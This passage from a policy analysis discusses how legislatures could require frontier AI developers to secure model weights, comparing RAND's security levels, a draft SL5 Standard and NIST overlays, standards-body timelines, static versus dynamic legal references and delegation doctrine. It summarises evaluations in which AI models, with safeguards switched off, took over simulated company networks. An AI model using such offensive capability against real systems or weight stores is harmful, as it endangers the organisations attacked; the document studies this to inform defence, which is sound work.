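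A developer that said it was "at SL3" could mean that it had installed every measure on the list, that outside testers had failed to steal the weights, or that its managers thought criminals would fail. The claim might also cover only some copies of the weights. RAND considers five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's machines. A developer could meet SL3 for the servers that answer customers' questions while its researchers worked with less secure copies. Any law that requires companies to report a level should require one for each setting, with the evidence.

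### The cost to research

The experts RAND consulted argued most about measures that would slow work. Some were certain that a developer cannot secure its weights unless it sharply cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limiting the speed of outgoing data. Supporters considered it extremely useful and not very burdensome, while opponents said it would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

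RAND replies that researchers seldom need to read the full weights and can do most of their work through an interface that resists copying. If that is right, a company could keep hundreds of researchers productive while letting only a few people copy the weights. Building such an interface takes money and engineers' time, but the expense seems modest compared with that of training a frontier model.

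SL5 is harder to defend on these grounds. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because the company would have to test and sign it first. Thiergart and colleagues also accept that their limits on traffic between buildings might make it infeasible to train one model at several sites. As a speculative alternative, they suggest carrying updates between sites on physical media once a day. More generally, they propose keeping the enclaves small and allowing faster, less restricted experiments on the rest of the isolated network.

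Thiergart and colleagues treat lost sales differently because they have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access. Their isolated network has no systems open to the public, so a law that required their version of SL5 for every frontier model would in effect stop developers from offering those models over the internet. RAND allows for a model in public use, but says that engineers still have to develop the equipment to protect one at SL5.

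Nobody in this debate has good estimates of the costs. RAND relied on experts whose estimates varied widely, and Thiergart and colleagues don't give any. On present evidence, the objection about research speed looks weak against SL3 and strong against a blanket requirement for SL5. It has less force against requiring SL5 for a few models that a developer uses only internally.

### Whether any of them could serve as law

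Before a legislature can sensibly make a document binding, it needs requirements for companies that an inspector can test, and somebody who maintains it and follows a known procedure for revising it. If the document has levels, it also needs a rule for deciding which level each model requires.

| | RAND's security levels | SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | NIST's AI overlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory wording | No, the measures are for information | In places, though companies define many details | No, use is optional |
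| Testable criteria | Some measures, but not the goals | Many, though some key numbers are missing | Few so far |
| Maintainer | Nobody with a duty to update it | SL5 Task Force | NIST |
| Revision procedure | None | Further versions planned, with feedback by email | Public drafts, comments and workshops |
| Matching levels to models | No rule | The developer decides which models qualify | NIST assumes moderate impact |

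None of the three is ready for a legislature to adopt whole. The SL5 Standard comes closest in its wording, because it includes requirements an engineer can measure. For example, shielding around the computers in an enclave must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion, across a stated range of frequencies. But this first version leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough, and figures still open to dispute are a poor basis for fines. Developers' staff also helped write the standard, which raises questions about delegation as well as quality.

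RAND's scale is more useful for stating a law's purpose. Legislators could require developers to be able to stop the attackers described in SL3, list a short set of controls, and have NIST or another agency maintain the details. Two-person approval for every copy of the weights and a minimum time for copying them would be good candidates, because an inspector can check both and neither requires the developer to disconnect from the internet. This would take more work than citing one of the documents, but each of them lacks something the law would need.

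The most serious omission is a rule for deciding which models need which level. RAND deliberately does not provide one, and describes the assessment of large-scale risks from models as a young field. Thiergart and colleagues apply their controls to models that pass capability thresholds, but let each developer set the thresholds, so a company could avoid the expense by setting them high. RAND mentions a better starting point, which is to protect a potentially risky model by default until somebody has assessed it. A statute could require SL3 for every model above a computing threshold unless the developer persuades the regulator that a particular model is less dangerous.

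SL5 also requires a suitable building and suitable chips, which take years to get. If the duty to meet SL5 begins only when a model passes a dangerous threshold, the developer will have neither at that point. A legislature that wants SL5 to be available has to require developers to prepare well before then, with a later trigger for putting the full controls into operation.

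## How fast standards bodies work

If a legislature asked today for a new international standard on protecting model weights, it would probably wait about three years and could wait more than six. AI hacking ability is changing much faster. Between April and December 2026, AI models went from breaking into a small, weakly defended test network to breaking into the hardest test network that a British government institute had built. How much the delay matters depends on which parts of a security standard go out of date.

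### From proposal to publication

A new ISO standard starts with a ballot, in which the national standards bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on the proposal. A majority of the participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. The committee then sets up a working group, which the current rulebook (ISO/IEC 2026) requires to hold its first meeting within 12 weeks. Nearly six months can therefore pass before the drafters meet.

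The working group has to agree on a draft by consensus. The committee then comments on it, ISO's wider membership votes on an "enquiry" draft, and sometimes a final vote follows. An older training document from Standards Norway, the country's ISO member, gives default lengths for the steps after the working group's draft: 8 weeks for the committee draft, 8 for translation, 12 for the enquiry vote and 8 for any final vote, or 36 weeks in total. The same document allows up to 36 months for the whole project, so most of the time goes into writing the text and settling disagreements about it.

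According to Japan's standards organizations (JISC/JSA, 2026), ISO cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though the committee can get one extension of up to a year. A proposal can also spend up to two years as a "preliminary" item before the first ballot, so a committee could take more than six years without breaking a rule. The shortest route takes about nine months. It goes straight from the proposal to the enquiry draft, which in practice requires an almost finished text at the start.

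CEN and CENELEC follow a similar sequence, with a public enquiry and a formal vote. A European standard takes six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to cut that to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

NIST staff write a draft, publish it for comment, revise it and decide when it is finished, with no vote required. This can be quick, but the current revision of SP 800-53 took just over three years to go from first public draft, in August 2017, to final text, in September 2020.

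### How often the main documents change

ISO and the IEC have published three editions of ISO/IEC 27001, in 2005, 2013 and 2022. Certified companies had until October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, so they could take three years after its publication to adopt a control that was new in that edition.

NIST first published SP 800-53 in 2005 and revised it in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2013 and 2020, with the gaps growing from one year to seven. The August 2025 release took far less time because it was a much smaller change. An executive order in June directed NIST to add guidance on software updates, and NIST published three new entries less than three months later.

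Work on the AI overlays, COSAiS, has been slower than NIST hoped. NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, the most advanced document on its project page was still the annotated outline from January. NIST is writing the five planned overlays one at a time.

### The late European standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act*. One standard, on quality management for organizations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The others are still in development.

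Slides that the Council of the EU published attribute the slow pace to technical complexity, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The last reason is a drawback of wide participation, which is also one of the main arguments for using standards bodies.

The delay led the EU to postpone the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, giving the companies that provide them 16 more months without the new duties. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mostly gained the EU time.

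A standard for securing model weights would come later, because as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models. If it did so in January 2027 and the first text again took 41 months, that text would appear in mid-2030. CEN and CENELEC have also had little capacity for other work. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), in September 2025 they paused registration of AI proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until they had finished the public enquiry on the requested standards and dealt with the comments. That pause would have delayed any proposal on weight security.

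The EU avoided a similar postponement for general-purpose models because it had the code of practice. That is a good reason for legislators to write a duty that can apply without the standard.

### What AI attackers could do by December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defenses. An attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, and that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

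The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders followed many recommended practices and, unlike on earlier ranges, did not plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

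| Period | Standards | AI hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss their first deadline | Before April, no model can complete the institute's expert-level hacking exercises |
| January to April 2026 | NIST outlines its first AI overlay | Claude Mythos Preview completes 73 percent of those exercises and beats the small network |
| October to December 2026 | The first requested European AI standard appears, while NIST's project page lists no draft overlay | Two models beat the hardest network in every completed run |

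The institute also measures the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that pace held for the 36 months of an ISO project, the length would grow about 200-fold. The trend could slow, but so far newer models have exceeded it.

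None of this proves that an AI model could steal a frontier developer's weights. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A simulated company network also differs from a training cluster. Most importantly, a thief who controls a network still has to get a very large file out of it, possibly past a hardware limit on transfer speed.

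The results suggest that some assumptions in the standards are out of date. In 2024, RAND graded attackers largely by their skill, staff and money. If $168 buys a competent overnight intrusion, an amateur with the right model might do what RAND expected only of professionals. The measures listed for SL1 would then no longer stop the amateurs they were meant to stop. The scale would still make sense, but someone would have to reassign the measures to different levels.

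Amateurs cannot easily get a leading model without its safeguards, but they can download open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that these lagged the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025. Its later tests found a shorter lag, though it warned that this result might not hold for the big jumps since February 2026. Even a one-year lag would be much shorter than the time it takes to write an international standard.

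Faster break-ins also make the blanks that SP 800-53 leaves for organizations to fill in, such as how often to review logs, more important. With weekly reviews, a 15-hour intrusion and a 22-hour copying job would both fit between one review and the next.

### Ways to go faster

Standards bodies have several shortcuts, and most of them save time by asking fewer people to agree.

NIST began a pilot of "zero drafts" in 2025. It collects suggestions from anyone interested, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a private standards body as a starting point. The early topics were testing AI systems and documenting models and data sets, not weight security. A zero draft shortens the writing stage, which is usually the longest, and might let a committee use ISO's nine-month route. The standards body still votes, so this shortcut preserves more consensus than most. But NIST chooses the structure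 and starting assumptions, which members from other countries may want to reopen.

Minor releases suit small corrections. NIST took comments on the August 2025 release of SP 800-53 for about two weeks, which is probably enough time to review three new entries but far too little to review a new baseline. NIST did not change the baselines, so a law that required only the high baseline would not have required the new entries.

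*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explains that "any stakeholder or community of interest" may write an overlay, for a whole system or a single need. The SL5 Task Force published its first, incomplete draft in only a year, partly because it did not have to satisfy a national or international membership. A legislature that cited the draft would be relying on the judgment of a fairly small group.

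ISO also publishes technical specifications and other lighter documents for subjects that are not ready for a full standard. The committee generally has to vote to approve them, but ISO's whole membership does not. Such documents could suit weight security, where experts agree on some measures but still dispute others. In the EU, however, complying with a technical specification does not give a company the presumption of conformity. The Commission's October proposal would allow wider use of outside specifications and interim texts, but Parliament and the Council have not adopted it.

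In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed the late AI standards to go straight to publication after a successful enquiry, without a formal vote, and asked for small groups of experts to finish the drafts. They called this departure from their usual process "exceptional", and several of the key people involved opposed it, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). Yet CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication the default, with a formal vote only if the drafters make technical changes after the enquiry. A year after the October 2025 measures, the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission for more openness about the drafting in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

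Smaller groups may well produce better technical text. But legislatures often cite a standard because many interested parties have examined it, and they have less reason to cite one that was rushed. Even with these measures, the first European standard took another year.

### Whether an old standard can still be right

Defenders of the general standards can reply that speed matters less than it seems, because attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses. The NCSC's observations support this reply. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency noticed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that established practice could prevent nearly all of what it had seen. The attackers' tools were also noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. When models from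 four leading companies reached real systems during tests that summer, they mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

The edition histories also suggest that security controls change slowly. Of the 93 controls in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, 82 came from the previous edition in some form, despite the nine-year gap. SP 800-53 has included two-person approval since at least 2013, so a developer that lets one administrator copy the model weights can't blame an outdated catalog.

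This defense has limits. The NCSC was mostly describing attacks on ordinary organizations, many of which neglect the basics, rather than a state's attempt to steal from a frontier developer. Zero Energy had better security than many real networks, and two models still got through it. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 also added 11 controls, including data leakage prevention, which is unusually relevant to model weights. A law that cited the 2013 edition would have covered most of the same controls but not data leakage prevention.

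On balance, the reply is convincing about the controls but much less so about the numbers that go with them, such as deadlines. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organizations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Installing updates is old advice, and SP 800-53 already requires it but lets each organization choose the deadline. A developer that wrote "30 days" in 2020 would need to change only that number. An agency with the power to set the number could do so in a few months, without waiting for NIST to revise SP 800-53.

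## Fixed edition or latest edition: static and dynamic references

When a standards body publishes a new edition, a static reference keeps the old edition in force until lawmakers amend the reference, while a dynamic reference adopts the new edition automatically.

Some citations don't make clear whether they are static or dynamic. Suppose a statute requires developers to implement "SP 800-53 Revision 5". NIST added three entries to Revision 5 in August 2025 without renaming it. A developer could argue that the statute means the 2020 text, and a regulator could argue that it includes the new entries. A drafter who wants a fixed edition should therefore give its date, and one who wants the latest edition should write "as revised".

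A fixed edition's requirements can still change, because standards cite other standards. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once proposed incorporating a fire code on combustible dust that required compliance with 36 other codes, which in turn cited more. Bremer points out in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* that a citation inside a standard may have no date, and that it may be unclear whether the cited document is binding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the documents cited in one standard it had incorporated were not requirements. If a regulator took the same view of the draft SL5 Standard, ten of its 43 controls would lose most of their content, because their guidance is mainly to follow SP 800-161.

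### The federal rule for agencies

Federal agencies must use static references in their regulations. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a), the statute on publishing rules, the Director of the Federal Register must approve each document they incorporate, and the approval covers only one edition. The governing regulation, 1 CFR part 51, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), provides that "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." Agencies still had to cite a specific edition in August 2026, according to eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?* To adopt a newer edition, an agency must publish a notice, amend its regulation and file a copy of the new text. This typically requires a full rulemaking, with a published proposal and a public comment period.

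Bremer defends this rule despite its inconvenience. It lets companies find out what the law required on any given day, and it lets the public comment before a change becomes binding. It also makes the agency judge each edition for itself, since a new edition may not serve the public as well as the last. A dynamic reference to a private body's text may also run into constitutional limits on delegating lawmaking power.

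Regulations that cite a fixed edition fall behind as standards change. In 2012, OSHA's rules still cited crane standards from the 1960s. Manufacturers built to current standards, so an employer could technically break the law by using a safer, modern crane.

Both provisions bind only federal agencies, not Congress or the states. Section 552(a) covers what agencies must publish before they can enforce it, and part 51 covers how they get the Director's approval. A statute doesn't need that approval, and Congress can give an agency a different procedure. It did so for toys in 2008, when it made a private body's safety standard binding and let revisions take effect automatically unless an agency objected. States publish their rules under their own laws, so a state legislature can write "the current version" of a standard into a statute, subject to constitutional limits.

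The AI bills now before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Under the federal rule, that regulator would by default have to name a fixed edition of any security standard it incorporated. If Congress put the regulator inside NIST, it could also have trouble incorporating NIST's own publications, because the Director of the Federal Register assumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for incorporation and approves them only in unusual cases. Congress could avoid both problems with a sentence in the statute.

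### How the Pentagon stopped a dynamic reference

A standard contract clause requires defense contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to follow SP 800-171. They must use the version "in effect at the time the solicitation [the government's invitation to bid] is issued" unless the contracting officer authorizes another, as Morrison Foerster's *A Sigh of Relief* explains. The revision is therefore fixed for each contract but can change from one contract to the next. A company that answered solicitations from April and June 2024 could have had to follow two revisions, perhaps on the same computers.

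The Pentagon prevented this on May 2, 2024, twelve days before NIST released Revision 3. It issued a class deviation, an order that changes a standard clause across a group of contracts. The order held contractors to Revision 2 and took effect immediately, according to *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024). The law firm Morrison Foerster called the result it prevented "absurd and impractical".

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Issues Class Deviation on Cybersecurity Standards* (2024) gave the main reason as allowing industry "a more deliberate transition". The department also wanted time to align its own side of the process, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Addresses Cyber Standards for Covered Contractor Info Systems*.

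Both reasons look sound given what NIST changed. Revision 3 has fewer requirements than Revision 2 but is not easier to meet. *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained*, a guide from the security vendor Petronella Technology Group, notes that NIST consolidated the list by moving text, not by removing obligations. NIST also added groups of requirements on planning, acquiring systems and services, and supply chain risk. Lockheed Martin's *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD's "Just-in-Time" Class Deviation* (2024) called the move to Revision 3 "a significant undertaking for the industry". Snodgrass's *CMMC Update* (2026) put the extra work at about 30 percent but did not show how it reached that figure.

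The Pentagon also did not publish its values for the blanks in Revision 3 until 2025, so a contractor bound by Revision 3 in May 2024 would have had to meet requirements without knowing some of the values. The Pentagon's scoring system used the 110 requirements of Revision 2, so assessors would have scored contractors against a different list from the one in their contracts.

More than two years later, defense contractors were still on Revision 2. In July 2026, the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) confirmed Revision 2 as the baseline and suspended the next phase of the Pentagon's certification program. The Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, was still enforcing Revision 2 in September, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).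 A later Pentagon deviation is also called "Revision 3", and Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* addresses the confusion this caused. Such confusion is another reason for a law to cite documents by their full title and date.

The rest of the federal government may adopt a different revision. The contract rule it proposed for all agencies in January 2025 required Revision 2, even though Revision 3 had been out for eight months (Mondaq, *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Proposed Rule to Implement Controlled Unclassified Information Program*). A new version of the rule, proposed in June 2026, would require Revision 3 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Cozen O'Connor's *Start Spreading the News* points out that contractors would again have a fixed version to follow. The comment period closed on July 23, and Secureframe's *The FAR CUI Rule* describes the rule as awaiting finalization.

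If the government adopts this proposal while the Pentagon keeps its deviation, a company with civilian and defense contracts may have to satisfy both revisions. Snodgrass thinks the government-wide rule could instead override the Pentagon's and move defense contractors to Revision 3 sooner than they expect. The Secretary of Defense may have to make a similar choice for AI, because Congress told the department to draw on the NIST SP 800 series in its AI security framework but did not specify any editions.

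The episode shows that someone needs the power to suspend a dynamic reference. The Pentagon controlled its contract clause, so it could change the clause with one order. If a state had required AI developers to follow "the current version of SP 800-171", its regulator could not have suspended the switch to a new version unless the statute allowed it.

But the Pentagon's temporary measure has lasted much longer than a company should need to change its security program. Meanwhile, contractors have not had to meet the new supply chain requirements, even though a compromised supplier is one of the main ways a developer could lose its model weights. Whoever has the power to delay a revision should also have a deadline for deciding when it will apply.

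### Nevada and Ohio

Nevada uses a dynamic reference in a binding requirement. A business that accepts payment cards must comply with the current version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard by the date set by the council that maintains it. This private council, founded by the large card companies, therefore decides both what this part of Nevada law requires and when businesses must comply.

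Nevada's automatic adoption of each new edition of the card council's standard probably surprises few merchants, because their contracts with banks and card companies generally require them to follow it anyway. The statute adds legal force to a duty they already have. Frontier developers have no comparable contracts requiring them to follow each new edition of a NIST or ISO standard, so a similar clause on securing model weights would give the standards body far more practical power than Nevada gave the card council.

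Ohio's statute gives companies more choice and more time. A company sued over a data breach has an affirmative defense if its security program reasonably conforms to the current version of one of several frameworks, including SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. After a final revision comes out, the company has one year to conform to it. The statute protects information about people, so it would not directly cover the theft of model weights, but a legislature could borrow its design.

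SP 800-171 shows how such a deadline interacts with other laws. An Ohio company relying on that document for its legal defense had until May 2025 to move to Revision 3, while the Pentagon was still holding its contractors to Revision 2. A defense contractor could have met both revisions or relied on a different framework in Ohio. Having several frameworks to choose from makes a bad revision easier to avoid, but it also lets a company choose the least demanding one. A company that misses the deadline loses only the legal defense, which it might never need.

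Ohio also allows the same one-year period for every final revision, whatever it contains. A year is more than enough for a change to a password rule but may be much too short for a change that requires new hardware or a new building.

### Five designs between the two

A hypothetical case shows how the designs differ. A law passed in January 2027 requires developers to implement the 2027 edition of a standard for protecting model weights. On March 1, 2028, the standards body publishes a new edition that adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes theft harder. The new edition also drops two-person approval for copies sent between a developer's own data centers, which makes it easier for one dishonest administrator to move the weights somewhere less secure.

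| Design | When must the developer install the speed limit? | When may it drop two-person approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | Only if lawmakers amend the law | Only if lawmakers amend the law |
| Latest edition | March 1, 2028 | March 1, 2028 |
| Fixed edition, with a review every two years | After the January 2029 review, if the agency adopts the change | After the January 2029 review, if the agency adopts the change |
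| Automatic update after 180 days, unless the agency objects within 90 | August 28, 2028 | August 28, 2028 |
| Agency approval of each revision | On the date the agency sets, if it approves | On the date the agency sets, if it approves |
| Equivalence rulings | Never, though it may choose to | When the agency rules that its security is at least as effective without it |
| Minimum edition, with newer ones allowed | Never, unless it chooses the 2028 edition | As soon as it follows the whole 2028 edition |

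**Scheduled review.** The developer keeps following the 2027 edition. It can plan because it knows when the agency will next consider a change, but the agency won't review the speed limit for at least ten months, and a new rule would probably take longer. A revision published just after a review would not be considered for almost two years. Congress avoided this delay in its law on all-terrain vehicles, which gives the Consumer Product Safety Commission 120 days after learning of a revision to propose an amendment and another 180 days to finish it. In the invented case, notice on March 1 would lead to a proposal by June 29 and a final rule by about December 26, 2028. The Commission adopts only the changes it considers reasonably related to safe performance, so an AI regulator with similar power could accept the speed limit and leave two-person approval in place.

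**Automatic update after a delay.** The table uses the periods in the 2008 toy safety law. ASTM International, a private standards body, must notify the Commission when it proposes to revise its toy standard. The revision becomes federal law 180 days after the notice, unless the Commission determines within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. The developer would learn by May 30, 2028, whether the agency objected to the new edition. If the agency did not object, the developer would have another 90 days to install the hardware.

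The weakness of this design is that an overworked agency approves a revision by missing the deadline. In the example, two-person approval would disappear if nobody at the agency noticed the deletion in time. Bremer found that agencies consistently said they lacked the resources to examine every revision of every standard they cite. The toy safety law requires ASTM to announce its revisions but not to explain what changed. A law on model weights should require the standards body, or a developer that wants the update, to submit a list of every change.

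Ohio's version has no agency veto. Under it, the developer would have until March 1, 2029, to install the speed limit but could probably move to the new edition immediately. Once it had the hardware, it could stop requiring two-person approval for those copies long before the deadline.

**Agency approval of each revision.** Part 51 already requires essentially this kind of approval. The EU's harmonized standards work similarly, because a revised text gives companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Under this approach, the developer keeps following the 2027 edition until the agency acts, however long that takes.

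An agency can sometimes act faster through a direct final rule. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, publishes the finished rule, usually takes comments for 60 days, and lets the rule take effect if nobody files a serious objection. This works well for uncontroversial changes, but a developer that did not want to buy the new hardware could delay the speed limit with one well-argued comment. Bremer suggests that once somebody has filed a petition explaining the changes, the agency should be able to answer such objections and go ahead. For swimming pool drain covers, Congress made approval faster still by letting the Commission adopt a revision it considers to be in the public interest after giving 30 days' notice. That might be enough time when a revision deletes a requirement, but not when developers have to install equipment in several data centers.

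Agencies can update guidance without a rulemaking. Bremer still advises against moving the standard into guidance, because an agency may be unable to punish a company for ignoring it unless the company has also broken the underlying rule.

**Equivalence rulings.** The law stays with the 2027 edition, but a developer can ask to follow the new one. The US Coast Guard similarly lets manufacturers of marine equipment build to a newer standard if they show that the result is at least as effective as the regulation requires. In the invented case, the developer would argue that the speed limit on outgoing traffic makes up for dropping two-person approval. The agency should probably refuse, because the speed limit does not stop an administrator from copying the weights to a poorly guarded site within the company, and the new edition no longer requires anyone else to approve the copy.

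OSHA deals with the same problem after the fact. When an employer follows a newer edition, OSHA inspectors can issue a notice of a "de minimis" violation, meaning one with no direct effect on safety. The Coast Guard's approach is better for protecting model weights, because the developer learns whether the newer edition is acceptable before it removes a safeguard. Neither approach makes a reluctant developer improve its security.

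**A minimum edition.** A law could require "the 2027 edition or any later edition". A developer would then never break the law by keeping up to date, which solves OSHA's crane problem. But it could stay with the 2027 edition indefinitely and never install the speed limit. It could also adopt the 2028 edition and stop requiring two-person approval between its data centers, so the 2027 edition would not really be a minimum. To make it one, the law would have to keep certain controls compulsory whichever edition a developer chooses. It should also bar developers from combining the easiest parts of both editions.

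### Old standards against sudden changes

Obsolescence is a practical problem as well as a security one, because an old edition can become impossible to use. OSHA has complained that employers struggle to comply with an outdated standard once it becomes difficult to obtain. Companies with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates had to move to the 2022 edition by October 2025, so a law that still required certification to the 2013 edition would require a certificate that auditors no longer provide.

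Supporters of dynamic references also argue that they prevent divergence. If every state cited the latest edition, a developer would have one text to follow, whereas states with fixed references might each cite a different edition. This works only if every jurisdiction uses dynamic references. The Pentagon's original clause and Ohio's statute both followed new revisions of SP 800-171, but in 2025 the Pentagon required Revision 2 while Ohio's defense required Revision 3.

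The unpredictability of automatic updates is a bigger problem for securing model weights than for most kinds of security. A developer can change how it reviews logs within days, but it may need years to obtain new chips or a shielded building. If an update required either with only a few months' notice, even a conscientious developer would break the law. The agency should be able to set a later date for changes that involve hardware or construction and keep the rest of the revision on schedule.

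Fair notice is easier to provide. Standards bodies usually circulate drafts before publishing, so a large developer with staff on the committee is unlikely to be surprised. A smaller company may first hear of a revision when it is published, but a delay of several months before it takes legal effect gives the company time to read it. The agency can also keep a public list of which edition applied on which dates, so that nobody has to work this out after a theft.

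Delay does not prevent a new edition from weakening the standard or conflicting with the purpose of the law. Some agencies told Bremer that updating was not always desirable. The risk seems real for weight security, where developers' own staff help write some of the texts. The EU's code of practice, for example, lost its SL3 commitment within four months, though between a draft and the final text rather than between editions.

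For weight security, the toy safety law looks like the best of these models if it is changed so that deletions need the agency's explicit approval. New requirements could still take effect automatically after a delay unless the agency objected. If the agency did nothing, developers in the invented case would have to install the speed limit and keep two-person approval. This might sometimes preserve a useless control, but that is a smaller mistake than dropping a necessary one.

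Separating additions from deletions would take some work. SP 800-171 lost 13 requirements between revisions, largely because NIST merged them, so simply counting requirements would overstate how many duties were deleted. The standards body would need to provide a table showing where each old requirement went. Until the agency has checked the table, any requirement without a clear successor should stay in force.

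## Who may write the law: delegation to standards bodies

Suppose a state requires developers to follow "the current edition" of an ISO standard for protecting model weights. ISO publishes a new edition that requires a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, and the state fines a developer for not installing one. The developer's lawyers can make the old argument that only the legislature may make law. They would say that the reference lets ISO change the law without a vote, so both the reference and the fine are invalid.

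The argument against letting standards bodies write law relies on the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on how far a legislature may delegate its lawmaking power. Static references mostly avoid this limit because legislators can read a fixed edition before they vote. For dynamic references, which adopt later editions automatically, courts generally accept that lawmaking belongs to the legislature, but they disagree about how much detail it can leave to a standards body and whether that body is really the one changing the law.

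### Federal law and the agency's last word

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but federal courts let Congress leave the details to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning a clear general policy and limits on what the agency may do. The test is lenient. The Supreme Court has not used it to strike down a delegation in about 90 years, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

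The Court has been less forgiving when Congress gives power to private businesses. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they were regulating. In 1940, the Court upheld a later law under which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or modify.

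In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied both coal cases to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and a private nonprofit owned by an association of those companies estimates how much it will need. The challengers argued that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3, reasoning that the estimates could not take effect without the FCC's approval and that it did not matter how often the FCC approved them.

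Under federal law, only Congress may legislate, but a private body does not change the law if an agency makes the final decision. An AI regulator could therefore adopt every new edition of an ISO standard without delegating legislative power to ISO, provided it decided whether to adopt each edition itself.

The law is less clear when the agency stays silent. Under the FCC's rules, the amount that companies must contribute counts as approved if the agency takes no further action for 14 days. The Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the estimates and published the amount before the 14 days began. Under the toy safety law, a revision becomes law unless the agency objects in time, without any earlier agency decision. A similar law on model weights would be easier to challenge than one requiring the agency to approve each revision, although the agency's right to object would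 help defend it.

A long dispute over horse racing shows how much control the government must keep over a private body that writes rules. In 2020 Congress authorized a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules for the sport. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule was a bad idea. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the FTC repeal, add to or modify the rules.

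Duncan (2026) wrote for the same court in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the change had solved the rulemaking problem. But the court struck down the Authority's power to investigate, fine and sue people without the FTC's permission. Duncan compared this to letting private car enthusiasts pull drivers over and ticket them, with the police reviewing the fines afterward. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has upheld the same powers. Until the Supreme Court settles the disagreement, a law on weight security should leave the power to punish developers with a public agency, whoever writes the standard.

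Congress can still call for a standard that changes over time. The challengers in the FCC case objected that the statute described subsidized service as "evolving". The U.S. Supreme Court answered that technology made an evolving definition almost inevitable, and that the FCC could still fund only services that met the statute's fixed criteria. It also noted that an agency needs more guidance for rules affecting the whole economy than for a narrow technical question. Rules on weight security would directly affect only a few companies, so a statute could probably satisfy the test by naming the attackers that developers must stop and leaving the choice of measures to an agency.

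### The Pharmacopeia and the actuaries

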